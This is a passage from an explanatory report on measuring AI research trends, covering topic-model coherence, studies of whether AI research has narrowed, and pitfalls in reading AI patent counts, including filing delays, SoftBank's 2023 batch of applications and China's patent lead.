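Perplexity measures prediction, but a model can predict well and still have topics that make no sense to a reader, so analysts also measure coherence, the tendency of a topic's top words to appear in the same documents. A common version takes ln(P(a,b) / (P(a) × P(b))) for each pair of top words and averages the results. If "scan" appears in 2% of abstracts, "patient" in 5% and both in 0.6%, they occur together six times as often as expected by chance, and the pair scores 1.8. Topic diversity is the proportion of distinct words among the top ten words of all topics, and it is low when several topics repeat the same words.

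These scores don't establish which method is best. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) reports that BERTopic outperformed LDA on both coherence and diversity. But the LDA model was a weak baseline, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and ten topics, a number based on a "rough expectation". *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* (2025) compared the two on more than 24,000 Belgian Dutch texts about daily life. On one coherence measure, LDA scored 0.543 with 120 topics and BERTopic 0.341 with 76. LDA's topics were also more diverse, but BERTopic did better on the three other coherence measures. An analyst who reported only one of the four coherence measures could therefore have favored either method.

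In *Mapping the Unseen in Practice*, Benz, Pradier and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to all 34,797 articles that biology professors in Switzerland wrote between 2008 and 2020. The overall maps of the field were similar, but the methods differed greatly in how they handled concepts with several aspects, such as "gene". A chart of broad areas might therefore look similar with either method, while a chart of a concept like "gene" might not.

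*От STM до GPT* ("From STM to GPT") compared three methods of finding topics in 3,170 abstracts about AI in dentistry from 2019 to 2025. The first was the structural topic model, a relative of LDA that lets a topic's share depend on the year of publication. The second grouped embeddings, much as BERTopic does, and the third used the language model GPT-4o to propose topics directly. The structural model produced the most compact and clearly separated topics. GPT-4o wrote good names and summaries, but its topics overlapped more and had vaguer boundaries. The paper recommends combining the methods rather than relying on GPT-4o alone.

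People can check a model more directly by reading documents from each topic, or by trying to spot an unrelated word that someone has added to a topic's top words. They can also use outside evidence. Mathew and colleagues looked at which topics were strong in which conferences and journals. A topic about software testing, for example, should be prominent at testing conferences. For a trend, though, the most useful test is whether the line keeps its shape when the analyst changes the model, the settings and the documents.

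### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested a trend in this way in *A narrowing of AI research?* They were concerned that the success of deep learning would lead researchers to abandon other approaches too early, much as carmakers settled on the combustion engine. The field would then have few alternatives if deep learning's weaknesses proved serious.

Researchers downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. About 89,000 belonged to four categories for AI and machine learning. To catch AI work in other fields, the researchers identified words typical of those categories and added papers from elsewhere that used them unusually often. Of the resulting AI papers, 94% dated from after 2012 and 60% from after 2018.

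The team identified topics with topSBM, which builds a network from the words in the abstracts, divides it into groups and determines the number of topics automatically. It found 750 topics, and the team removed 193 that were too common or too short to mean much, including one that began "using demonstrates previously reported".

They measured the diversity of the remaining topics in three ways. Balance is how evenly research is spread over the topics. The Rao-Stirling index also depends on how far apart the topics are, so two topics that rarely appear in the same paper add more diversity than two that often do. Weitzman's measure adds up the distances in a family tree of the topics, regardless of the topics' sizes. The table shows all three measures for an imaginary field with four topics, each at a distance of 1 from the others.

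| Measure | Calculation | Four topics at 25% each | One at 70%, three at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, as concentration (lower is more diverse) | Sum of squared shares | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Rao-Stirling | Sum of share × share × distance over all ordered pairs | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Weitzman | Sum of distances in the tree | 3 | 3 |

Weitzman's measure does not change when one topic takes over, as long as the small ones survive. Klinger and colleagues calculated each measure in three versions. By the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose and levelled off earlier.

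They then tested other methods, selecting AI papers by citations, replacing topSBM with LDA, and drawing 1,000 papers from each year so that recent work would not dominate the topics. Each test had 20 runs, with the number of topics chosen at random between 200 and 400. The results mostly agreed with the original finding of a rise in the mid-2010s, then stagnation and in some cases decline.

The team also compared papers from after 2015 that had a company-affiliated author with papers that had none, using 30 random samples of 1,000 from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendations and graphics processors, while academics did relatively more on medical scans, health care and ethics. Company papers also received about twice as many citations on average (26.5 against 13.6).

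The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The team ran regressions on 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, controlling for the number of papers and the year. Companies are less diverse in all 12 estimates for balance and Rao-Stirling, and the published table marks every one as statistically significant. But the t-values in the same table (each estimate's distance from zero in standard errors) exceed 2 in only three cases. Some universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the narrowest organisations.

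Klinger and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Some diversity may only reflect habit or a lack of equipment, and measures that rely on shares can miss a growing range of ideas in a fast-growing field. Their data include only what people posted on one site, and the analysis is descriptive, so it can't show that companies caused any narrowing. The title also overstates the main result, which is a plateau. The charts rescale every series to a common standard, so they show when diversity changed but not whether the change was large.

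Newer studies show clearer signs of concentration, though none repeats this analysis. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the five largest topics at ACL take a growing share of its papers, while older tasks such as working out which sense of a word is meant have levelled off or declined. Changes in labelling may explain part of this shift. If a translation paper now carries the keyword "large language models", the largest topic grows even though the work is still about translation.

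Bekkerman and colleagues measure how alike papers are without using topics. They turn each paper into a list of word frequencies and calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance between random pairs of papers from the same year. The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for papers with no words in common. They repeat the calculation with technical terms only. In both versions, the distance between computer science papers fell steadily from 2015 to 2025, meaning the papers became more alike. The decline began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. The team attributes the decline to the field's convergence on deep learning and generative AI.

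Klinger and colleagues found AI research still diversifying until about 2017, which seems to contradict this result, but the two teams studied different populations. If AI methods spread through the rest of computer science, papers across the whole discipline will share more vocabulary, even while AI research itself is diversifying.

Format may also explain some of the fall. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the share of computer science papers with a "Related Work" section rose from 32% to 66%, and that papers increasingly follow the same outline. But they report results with the standard phrases removed only for the health and life sciences, where removing them erased most of the decline.

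*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) concludes that scientists in other fields narrow their subjects when they adopt AI. The evidence is that samples of papers that use AI cover a smaller area in a space of embeddings than samples of papers that don't. This result doesn't show whether AI research itself is becoming broader or narrower.

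## What do patent counts show about AI, and how late?

In trend lines, analysts usually date a paper by the year it appeared, but they can date a patent by its first filing, its publication (normally 18 months after that filing) or its grant, which can take years longer.

A patent's filing date is closest to the research. Outsiders can first read about the invention on its publication date, and the grant date depends partly on how quickly examiners work. If an office hired more examiners and cleared its backlog, its grants would rise even if inventors filed no more applications than before.

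Counting patents by publication year instead of filing year can shift thousands of them to a later year. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) found that the Japanese company SoftBank owned nearly 3,000 patent families on generative AI (GenAI), almost all filed in 2023 and published in 2025. They would appear as a jump in 2023 on a chart by filing year and in 2025 on a chart by publication year. The 18-month delay between filing and publication is also only a norm. WIPO's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that some offices, including China's, publish sooner on average, so a worldwide series by publication year mixes shorter and longer delays.

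### Why the latest years look too low

Suppose inventors file 1,000 AI patent applications every month, and an analyst charts them by filing year at the end of 2026, when only those filed before July 2025 are public. The chart shows 12,000 for 2024, 6,000 for 2025 and none for 2026, although the filing rate never changed. If the analyst counts only granted patents by filing year, the false drop starts much earlier, because some applications from eight years ago are still waiting for a decision.

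The simplest correction is to leave out the incomplete years. Our World in Data's chart *artificial intelligence patents submitted* (2025), updated in October 2025, stops at 2020 for this reason. This makes the chart reliable, but it ends two years before ChatGPT's release.

Analysts can also scale up the incomplete years. If 40% of a year's filings are usually public by a certain date, an analyst who finds 4,000 by then would estimate a total of 10,000. This works only while publication speed stays the same. If more of the filings come from China, where publication is faster, a larger share will already be public and the estimate will be too high.

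WIPO avoids the problem by counting patents in the year they are first published. Each total is nearly complete soon after the year ends, but every event appears on the chart about a year and a half late.

Forward citations need a different correction. Stanford HAI found that most AI patents receive their first citation within two to three years of publication, so a recent patent can look unimportant only because it is new. To allow for this, Stanford HAI uses the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method in medical survival studies:

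S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over all times tᵢ up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of patents still uncited t months after publication, dᵢ is the number that receive their first citation at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were still uncited and under observation just before then. Suppose 60 patents have been public for three years and 40 for only one. In their first year, 12 of the older patents and 8 of the newer ones are cited. The 32 newer patents that are still uncited then leave the calculation, because they have been public for only a year. Over the next two years, 24 of the 48 remaining older patents are cited. The estimate is (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 24/48), so 40% are still uncited after three years. A simple count would give 56%, because only 44 of the 100 have been cited. The method assumes that newer patents will be cited at the same rate as older ones were at the same age.

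### WIPO's count of generative AI patents

The July 2026 update continues a series that starts in 2014. WIPO counts patent families and leaves out utility models, a lighter form of protection that some countries offer. The count includes families regardless of legal status, even if a patent office later refuses the application or the owner gives it up. About 89% of the GenAI families published between 2014 and 2023 were still active at the end of 2023.

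By these rules, GenAI families rose from 14,080 in 2023 to 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. The last two years produced more GenAI families than the previous ten combined. GenAI's share of all AI families grew much more slowly, from 6.1% in 2023 to 8.7% in 2025, because WIPO's total for AI also nearly doubled, from almost 230,000 families to more than 435,000. If GenAI had only kept its 2023 share, it would have reached about 26,500 families in 2025, so about half of the increase since 2023 matches the growth of AI patenting as a whole. SoftBank alone accounts for roughly 15% of the increase between 2024 and 2025.

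The totals also include mistakes. WIPO gathered candidates with keywords, classification codes and about 100 prompts to an AI search tool, then used a trained language model to remove patents that were not about GenAI. In a sample test, the model had 80% precision and 90% recall. At those rates, a total would be about 12% too high, and the true figure for 2025 would be near 33,600. But WIPO ran the test on patents published before 2024, and the error rates may have changed along with the vocabulary.

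Most patent families published in 2023 were first filed between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Those published in 2024 were mostly filed from mid-2022 to mid-2023, and those published in 2025 from mid-2023 to mid-2024. The doubling in 2025 therefore reflects the first full year of filings after ChatGPT. Patents inspired by OpenAI's o1, a model released in late 2024 that works through problems step by step, would mostly appear from 2026 onwards.

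Paper counts rose much sooner than patent counts. WIPO found more than 34,000 scientific publications on GenAI in 2023, over 45% of its total, but only about a quarter of the GenAI patent families were from that year. In 2024, WIPO predicted that patents would accelerate that year and in 2025 as the delay ran out, and they did. This is good evidence for the lag, although it doesn't show how much of the growth ChatGPT caused.

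Truncation still affects WIPO's count of international patent families, those published in two or more jurisdictions. Owners often file at home first and add other countries later, so some 2025 families will become international after the count. International GenAI families rose from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025, but their share of all GenAI families fell from about 14% to 9%. The lower share does not necessarily mean that inventions became less valuable, even though owners usually pay for protection abroad only when they expect to sell there. WIPO also notes that Chinese applicants, who account for most GenAI families, file mainly at home.

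### Older techniques kept growing

WIPO sorts GenAI patent families into five types of model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce artificial images and another to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in many image generators. A variational autoencoder compresses data and learns to generate new examples from the compressed form. An autoregressive model produces each item in a sequence from the ones before it.

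| Type of model | Families, 2023 | Families, 2025 | Growth | Share of GenAI families, 2023 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 881 | 14,100 | 16.0 times | 6% | 37% |
| GANs | 2,370 | 5,245 | 2.2 times | 17% | 14% |
| Diffusion models | 441 | nearly 4,000 | 9 times | 3% | 11% |
| Variational autoencoders | 562 | 2,370 | 4.2 times | 4% | 6% |
| Autoregressive models | 126 | 557 | 4.4 times | 1% | 1.5% |
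| All GenAI | 14,080 | 37,808 | 2.7 times | 100% | 100% |

The GAN row suggests that patents do not simply follow research 18 months later. The number of GAN families more than doubled, although their applications date mostly from mid-2023 to mid-2024, after Stable Diffusion and other diffusion-based image generators had become popular. WIPO itself says that GANs are no longer at the forefront of research. If an 18-month delay were the only difference, GAN families should have levelled off by 2025.

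This is partly because companies apply a technique long after researchers have moved on. GANs are still useful for sharpening images and making artificial training data. State Grid, a Chinese electricity company, owned more GAN patent families than any other company between 2014 and 2023. Patenting as a whole also grew, and the GAN share of GenAI families fell from 17% to 14%, so by that measure the technique is declining slowly.

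Wording may also account for some of the rise. A lawyer can write a claim that covers an image produced by "a GAN, a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model", and the patent could count under all three types even if the inventor used only one. This would also help explain why the patent count for variational autoencoders, another older technique, quadrupled.

In 2024, WIPO described GAN patenting as slowing, with only moderate growth over the previous three years. An analyst who extended that trend would have missed the doubling that followed.

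### Large language models and changing labels

The growth in patents on large language models is too large to be an artefact, but its exact size is uncertain. WIPO could match only about 25% of GenAI families from 2014 to 2023 to any of the five model types, because many applicants describe what a system does without naming the model behind it. The five types add up to 31% of GenAI families in 2023 and 69% in 2025. These totals are upper limits on the share of families matched to any type, because some families count under more than one. The matched share in 2025 was at least 37%, the share of large language models alone, which is already above the upper limit for 2023. Applicants therefore named their models more often in 2025, which raises the count for each type even if the underlying work stays the same.

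WIPO's searches also favour large language models. The published queries look for the other four types only in the title, abstract and claims, but the query for large language models also covers the description, the longest part of a patent. A patent can therefore be counted for a single mention of a language model in its description, whereas a GAN mentioned only there is missed. This probably inflates the 2025 ratio of nearly three to one between large language models and GANs.

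WIPO suspects that two of its categories lost patents to others because the vocabulary changed. The first is autoregressive models. Large language models are autoregressive by definition, since they write a text one piece at a time, each based on what came before. As "large language model" became the familiar phrase, applicants probably stopped using the older term. This explanation is plausible because WIPO's query for the category depends on a few phrases such as "autoregressive model". The category still more than quadrupled, so its growth looks weak only beside that of large language models. Combining it with the large language model category would remove most of the problem.

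The other case is speech, voice and music data. The number of GenAI patent families using it fell in 2024 and recovered to 3,538 in 2025, even as companies launched voice assistants, voice cloning and music generators. The number using text rose from about 3,400 in 2023 to nearly 11,800 in 2025. WIPO suggests that inventors now build voice systems on general language models, so their patents may be counted under text.

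This explanation is less convincing. WIPO's query for speech includes the patent offices' own codes for speech processing and phrases such as "speech recognition", and a patent family can count under both speech and text. A voice patent would drop out of the speech category only if it had neither the codes nor the phrases. Reading a few hundred of the 2025 text patents and counting those about voice could settle the question.

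### Published families and granted patents

Stanford HAI counted 131,121 AI patents granted in 2024, up 8.2% on the year before, and WIPO counted 435,000 families for 2025. WIPO counts an invention when the application first becomes public, while Stanford HAI counts it only after an office has granted a patent, so the gap between the totals doesn't show that AI patenting more than tripled in a year. Even for the same year, 2023, WIPO counted almost 230,000 published families, against the roughly 121,000 grants implied by Stanford HAI's growth rate.

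Dividing the first figure by the second does not give a success rate, because most patents granted in 2023 came from applications published in earlier years, when there were fewer. The two organisations also use different databases and different definitions of AI. Stanford HAI combines classification codes with a search for AI terms in titles and abstracts. A grant typically takes at least two years, so the 131,121 patents granted in 2024 include little of the work that followed ChatGPT.

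IFI Claims, which supplies the patent data for WIPO's count, publishes figures that match neither WIPO's nor Stanford HAI's. Its *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) puts worldwide AI grants at 107,279 for 2025, up 83% in three years. Joining this figure to Stanford HAI's for 2024 would show an 18% fall, although both series were rising. *IFI Insights* (2026) counts 209,518 AI applications worldwide in 2025, 23% of them on GenAI. That total is less than half of WIPO's, but the GenAI share is more than twice as large, so IFI Claims evidently defines AI more narrowly than WIPO and GenAI more broadly. The report describes the applications as filed in 2025, but most first filings from that year were still secret when it came out in July 2026, so the figure probably covers applications published in 2025.

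Patent figures can also change when news outlets report them. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports that GenAI makes up 16% of AI patents globally, but IFI Claims gives 16% for American applications and 23% worldwide.

Grants and applications can move in opposite directions. IFI Claims found that American AI grants had fallen by about 7% since 2023, while American applications on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, rose by 40% in 2025. It recommends using applications rather than grants to spot current technologies because the delay is much shorter. Grants are better for finding out which inventions have passed examination.

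Grant series also differ from one another. NCSES's *Priority patent families granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy* (2026), a US government series, dates each family by its first grant. Under that rule, the transformer patent family appears once, in 2019, and its later American and Canadian grants don't add to the count.

### What patents show well

Patents are most informative about what people use AI for, because an applicant has to describe a working invention. Stanford HAI describes a patent for a system that forecasts when and where a natural hazard will strike, finds infrastructure in aerial or satellite images, and maps the places at risk. Most Danish AI patents carry codes for energy and wind power rather than for general computing, so they show Denmark's energy industry adopting AI as well as the country inventing it.

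WIPO sorted the GenAI patent families of 2014–2023 into 21 fields of use. It put about 29,900 families, more than half, in a general category for software and other uses, mostly because their abstracts and claims named no specific field. Among the specific fields, life sciences had the most families (5,346), followed by document management and publishing (4,976) and business solutions (4,801). GANs appeared in 36% of the transport patents, twice their share in GenAI as a whole. WIPO explains that they can generate images for training self-driving cars.

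The owner's name can reveal uses that the subject categories miss. WIPO found only 105 GenAI families on energy management in those ten years, but State Grid owned 291 GenAI families, so most of its families must fall under other headings. Patent offices published another 853 of its families in 2024 and 2025, which WIPO links to running the grid more efficiently and predicting equipment failures. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) matches Stanford HAI's AI patents to a database of company ownership to identify each patent's parent company and industry.

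Shares of patent families also show changes within GenAI. Families on software and code rose from 339 in 2023 to 1,616 in 2025, nearly doubling their share of GenAI patents. Families on three-dimensional images rose from 908 to 2,484 over the same period. WIPO calls this strong growth, but it only kept pace with GenAI as a whole. Families on molecules, genes and proteins fell from 523 to 397, then rose to 766, and lost share overall. With numbers this small, a single year's change is a poor guide to the trend.

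Patent counts also show the move from GANs to large language models. Large language models overtook GANs in 2024, with about 5,500 patent families to 3,900. These figures come from subtracting WIPO's counts for other years from its running totals. In 2023, GAN families still outnumbered those on large language models by more than two to one, although ChatGPT had been public since November 2022.

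## Do patent counts show who leads in AI?

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, owns more GenAI patent families than any other company. WIPO counts 2,985, compared with 2,702 for the Chinese internet company Tencent. Only seven of SoftBank's families appeared before 2024. It filed almost all the others in 2023, and they became public in 2025 after the usual delay. SoftBank does some AI research, and a subsidiary is developing a Japanese language model called Sarashina, but the group is much better known for investing in AI companies than for building models.

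### SoftBank and Japan's rise

SoftBank's filings account for most of Japan's recent growth in GenAI patents. GenAI patent families from Japanese inventors rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, or 210% a year, and Japan overtook South Korea to rank third behind China and the United States. Without SoftBank, the 2025 figure would be about 860 and the growth about 47% a year, slower than China's 64% and the United States' 92% over the same two years.

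The law firm Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026) counts all of SoftBank's published Japanese applications, whether or not they concern GenAI. The count rose from 252 in 2023 to 10,600 in 2025, nearly as many as Toyota and Canon together had in 2024. Another 18,315 had appeared by August 2026. About 88% of the applications from 2025 and 2026 carry the classification code for business and administrative software, and only 15% carry the one for general data processing.

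WIPO therefore classified fewer than a third of SoftBank's 2025 applications as GenAI. If it classifies the same proportion as GenAI in 2026, Japan will gain roughly 5,000 more patent families from SoftBank alone.

Most of SoftBank's 2025 applications were published within days of each other. JPAA's *AI related inventions* (2025), a presentation from Japan's association of patent attorneys, counts about 9,800 SoftBank AI applications published between 1 and 9 April 2025. A later JPAA presentation (2025) gives "3,500+" for the whole of April, but the higher figure fits better with the law firm's total for the year. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so SoftBank probably filed most of them around the start of October 2023.

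That July, the company's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, had told shareholders that he had come up with about 630 inventions in eight months, most of them on AI (Son, 2023, *CEO Message*). He said ideas came to him in his sleep, and he sent photographs of his notebook to his team. He expected most to be "duds" and a few to be gems. TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* adds that he had set up and staffed five offices to file the patents.

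In May and June 2023, SoftBank also ran a contest in which employees across the group suggested uses for generative AI. They sent in about 52,000 ideas in ten days, and Son and an AI researcher on SoftBank's board heard the best 11. The letter does not connect the contest with the patent filings, but the timing is consistent with a link, and Son's own ideas could account for 9,800 applications only if each had led to about 16. According to JPAA, many of the inventions follow one template, in which a system automatically identifies a problem and generates a solution. Such a template lets a company turn a long list of problems into a long list of applications with little effort.

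A second contest, for students, ran from August to October 2025. SoftBank's published rules let it file patents on the ideas it receives. This contest came too late to explain any applications public by August 2026, and any filings based on it should start to appear in 2027.

Examiners have probably reviewed few of SoftBank's applications so far. In Japan, an applicant has three years from filing to request an examination, and the application lapses if nobody does. The number of grants over the next few years will show how many of its ideas SoftBank thought were worth the examination fee and examiners found to be new.

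SoftBank's batch may also have affected other statistics. The Japan Patent Office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2026) reports a notable rise in AI applications for business software between 2022 and 2023, and attributes it to the rapid development of generative AI. SoftBank probably accounts for part of the rise, though the office's definition must have excluded most of its applications, because the office counted only about 11,400 AI-related applications from all companies in 2023.

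Another surge in published patents should come around the middle of 2027, when Japanese applications filed in December 2025 become public. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) records 82,188 applications that month, against 30,507 in November. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) attributes the year's unusually high total, up 17%, to December. The office's figures support this, because filings in the other 11 months were almost the same as a year earlier. The totals don't show who filed the applications. On a chart by publication date, this one month of filings may look like a boom in Japanese invention.

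Fewer patents do not necessarily mean less research either. 凤凰网's *外媒：中国专利申请量领先全球 AI等核心专利位居第一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei Asia article, reports that Japan's share of all patent applications worldwide fell from 25% to 8% in 20 years. Koichi Sumikura, a professor of innovation policy in Tokyo, said Japanese companies had begun to concentrate on better applications and the fall was not necessarily bad. However, he found such a long decline worrying.

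### OpenAI and trade secrets

SoftBank is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, which had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025. Yet OpenAI released more notable AI models that year than any other organisation, according to the list Stanford HAI uses. The table compares the two measures for some of the largest patent owners and model developers.

| Organisation | GenAI patent families, 2014–2025 (WIPO) | Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
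|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2,985 | None listed |
| Tencent | 2,702 | None listed |
| Ping An | 2,240 | None listed |
| Baidu | 1,902 | 1 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 1,083 | 12 |
| Alibaba | 805 | 11 |
| OpenAI | 35 filings | 19 |
| Anthropic | Outside the top 25 | 7 |
| xAI | Outside the top 25 | 5 |

Of the five organisations with the most notable models, only Google and Alibaba are among the 25 largest patent owners. The two rankings also differ within China, where the insurer Ping An has 2,240 patent families and no model on the list, while the start-up DeepSeek has four models and too few patents to reach the top 25. The list of models is a weak measure too, because researchers choose its entries by hand and can miss a company like Tencent, which does develop models. But only very large gaps in the list could explain why the two rankings differ so much.

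Companies like OpenAI can rely on trade secrets instead of patents. A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes reasonable care to keep confidential, such as the recipe for training a model. The law protects the company against people who steal the information or break a promise to keep it confidential, but not against a rival who discovers the same thing independently. Unlike a patent applicant, the company pays no filing fees, doesn't wait for an examiner and doesn't have to disclose the information to the public. The protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

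Secrecy works well for a company that runs its models on its own servers, because customers see only the answers. Patenting a training method would show rivals how it works, and the owner would struggle to prove that a rival was using it, since the training happens inside the rival's data centre. Features that users can see are easier to copy, but the owner can also spot the copies.

OpenAI's filings fit this reasoning because they cover products, such as tools that write code, edit text or make images, rather than the design of the underlying models. WIPO infers that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and on moving faster than its rivals. The figure of 35 is somewhat low because it leaves out recent applications that were still confidential.

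### China's share and the subsidies behind it

The most common claim based on patent counts is that China leads in AI. According to Stanford HAI, 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024 were Chinese and 12.1% were American. The American share had been as high as 42.8% in 2015.

"Chinese" here probably means granted in China rather than granted to Chinese inventors. Another Stanford HAI patent chart lists the European Patent Office and WIPO beside the countries, which suggests that it sorts patents by office. The distinction matters little for China, where Chinese applicants filed 91.3% of core AI applications between 2014 and 2023, according to the Japan Patent Office. It could matter much more for the United States, where foreign applicants receive about half of all patents.

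The Japan Patent Office's count of applications shows a similar pattern to the grants. The office defines core AI by the classification code for neural networks and similar techniques, leaving out quantum computing. In 2014, applicants filed 1,226 such applications in China and 2,733 in the United States. In 2023, they filed 101,459 in China and 19,336 in the United States.

Dividing by population changes the ranking. South Korea had 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, Luxembourg 12.3, China 7.0, the United States 4.7 and Japan 4.3. Luxembourg's rate represents only about 80 patents, so one company could determine its rank.

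For two decades, Chinese local governments paid people to patent. Shanghai started in 1999, and most provinces followed within a few years. They refunded the official fees and often added a reward for granted patents, so an applicant could profit even if nobody used the invention. The economists Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated in 2015 that these schemes had raised patent counts by more than 30%. They also found that rewards for grants encouraged applicants to narrow their claims, which makes patents easier to obtain but less useful.

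In January 2021, China's national patent office ordered local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by the end of June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. Chinese generative AI patent families still grew by 64% a year between 2023 and 2025. This is fairly good evidence that the filings were mainly driven by something other than subsidies, although not necessarily by better research. Chinese companies that qualify as high-tech enterprises pay 15% corporate tax instead of 25%, and they need patents or other intellectual property to qualify. Many universities have also considered patents when deciding on promotions.

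### How the law on eligibility moves the counts

A court can change patent counts without affecting research. In the United States, nobody can patent an abstract idea. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (June 2014), the Supreme Court considered patents on using a computer as an intermediary to protect each side of a financial trade if the other failed to pay. The judges unanimously held that this was an abstract idea and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it eligible for a patent. Examiners now ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if it is, whether it adds anything inventive.

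AI inventions are often close to this line, because a model is a set of calculations on a computer. In 2020, economists at the US patent office studied the areas of technology that *Alice* affected most. The chance that an examiner's first decision would reject an application as ineligible rose by 31% in the 18 months after the ruling. It fell by 25% in the year after the office gave examiners new guidance in January 2019.

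AI patent grants can fall even when companies are inventing as much as before. Suppose companies file 1,000 AI applications every year, and a ruling cuts the share that succeed from 70% to 60%. Grants would fall from 700 to 600, a 14% decline. IFI Claims reports that American AI grants have fallen about 7% since 2023, which could reflect examiners' decisions or workload rather than less research. Counting published applications instead would largely avoid this problem.

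Companies may also change how they describe their inventions. After *Alice*, a lawyer had good reason to present an invention as a better way to train a neural network rather than a better way to price insurance. Patent offices could then classify the same work under an AI code instead of a business code, which would raise the AI count.

US rules on which AI inventions can be patented are still changing. In April 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Recentive v. Fox* that applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. Later that year, the patent office's new director overturned the rejection of an application on training a model for new tasks while preserving its performance on old ones, and made the decision binding on the office's judges.

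Patent rules also differ between countries, so national totals partly reflect differences in law. Japan accepts business software if the program and the hardware work together in a concrete way, and most of SoftBank's applications are in the business category. In the United States, *Alice* made such patents the hardest to obtain. But *Alice* can explain only a little of China's lead, since core AI applications in the United States still rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, while those in China rose more than eightyfold.

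### Measures of patent quality

Analysts who distrust raw counts often weight patents by some sign of value, such as whether the owner sought protection abroad. Owners did so for roughly 9% of 2025's GenAI patent families.

This measure reduces China's lead because Chinese applicants file mostly at home. It also depends on where a company sells. State Grid, which runs most of its network in China, has little reason to file a German patent on a method of predicting equipment failures, however good the method is. A Swiss company has to file abroad even for a modest invention because its home market is small.

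Forward citations, which a patent receives from later patents, are the usual alternative to patent counts. Stanford HAI found that American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. It contrasts the American figure with the United States' 12.1% share of grants, but that share is for 2024 alone, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The American share was much larger in the mid-2010s, and patents from those years have had longer to collect citations.

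Citation habits favour American patents too. American applicants must tell the examiner about any earlier work they know to be relevant, so their patents tend to list many references. Patents in every country also mostly cite others from the same country, a pattern known as home bias. Suppose two countries each produce 100 equally good patents, and 80% of each country's references are domestic. If patents from the first country list 20 references each and those from the second list five, the first country's patents will receive 1,700 citations and the second's 800, so the first will appear to have 68% of the influence.

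American filings cite Chinese patents much more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. This may mean that Chinese inventions matter to American companies, or only that American patents cite more sources overall.

Another measure is the share of patents that nobody ever cites. After adjusting for the age of the patents, Stanford HAI estimates it at 19% for the United States, 32% for Japan, 35% for Europe, 42% for South Korea and 44% for China. South Korea's share is nearly as high as China's, and Chinese subsidies can't explain it, so China's figure is not necessarily a sign of subsidised, low-value patents.

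The long-run estimate for China also relies on old patents, because only those have been public long enough for researchers to count citations after eight or ten years. They date from the years of generous subsidies and make up a small part of China's total. The estimate may therefore describe the patents of the early 2010s better than the tens of thousands that China now grants each year.

### Does China's volume reflect real research?

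Research papers and AI models give evidence that does not depend on patent offices. The table shows the ratio of China's count to the United States' count for both papers and models.

| Measure | China | United States | China per US unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2024 | About 98,000 | About 15,900 | 6.2 |
| Core AI patent applications, 2023 | 101,459 | 19,336 | 5.2 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited in AI, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
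| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% | 0.6 |

The best argument that the patents reflect real work is that China does well on other measures too. It had 33 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, while the American number fell from 64 to 46. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.) China also ranked above South Korea for notable models, where South Korea came third with only five. All 98,000 Chinese patents had also passed examination. And WIPO credits DeepSeek with showing in early 2025 that a developer could match strong reasoning models at a fraction of the assumed cost.

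The size of China's patent lead is a reason to doubt that patent counts show who leads in AI. If patents measured research the same way in both countries, China would be five or six times as productive as the United States, and no other measure in the table shows a gap close to that. Local subsidies, tax rules, a large home market and the habits of companies like Ping An are more plausible reasons for the lead. They make a Chinese company more likely to patent an idea that an American company would keep secret, publish or drop, but they don't mean the inventions are worthless.

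China's patents are therefore good evidence that many Chinese companies, universities and utilities are working on AI, but weak evidence that China is ahead. Tracking China's patent counts over time is more informative than comparing them with US counts, as long as the analyst allows for the end of the subsidies. Similarly, Japan's third place in GenAI patents mostly reflects one company's decisions in 2023, and Japan is not among the seven places that Stanford HAI lists for notable models in 2025.

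## What do doctoral theses show that other records do not?

The catalogue entry for a doctoral thesis can list the student's supervisor, examiners, department and degree, while a patent lists its inventors and owner, and a paper lists its authors and their institutions. Analysts can use the thesis details to study how a field trains its researchers and which other departments take up its methods.

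### Supervisors and research groups

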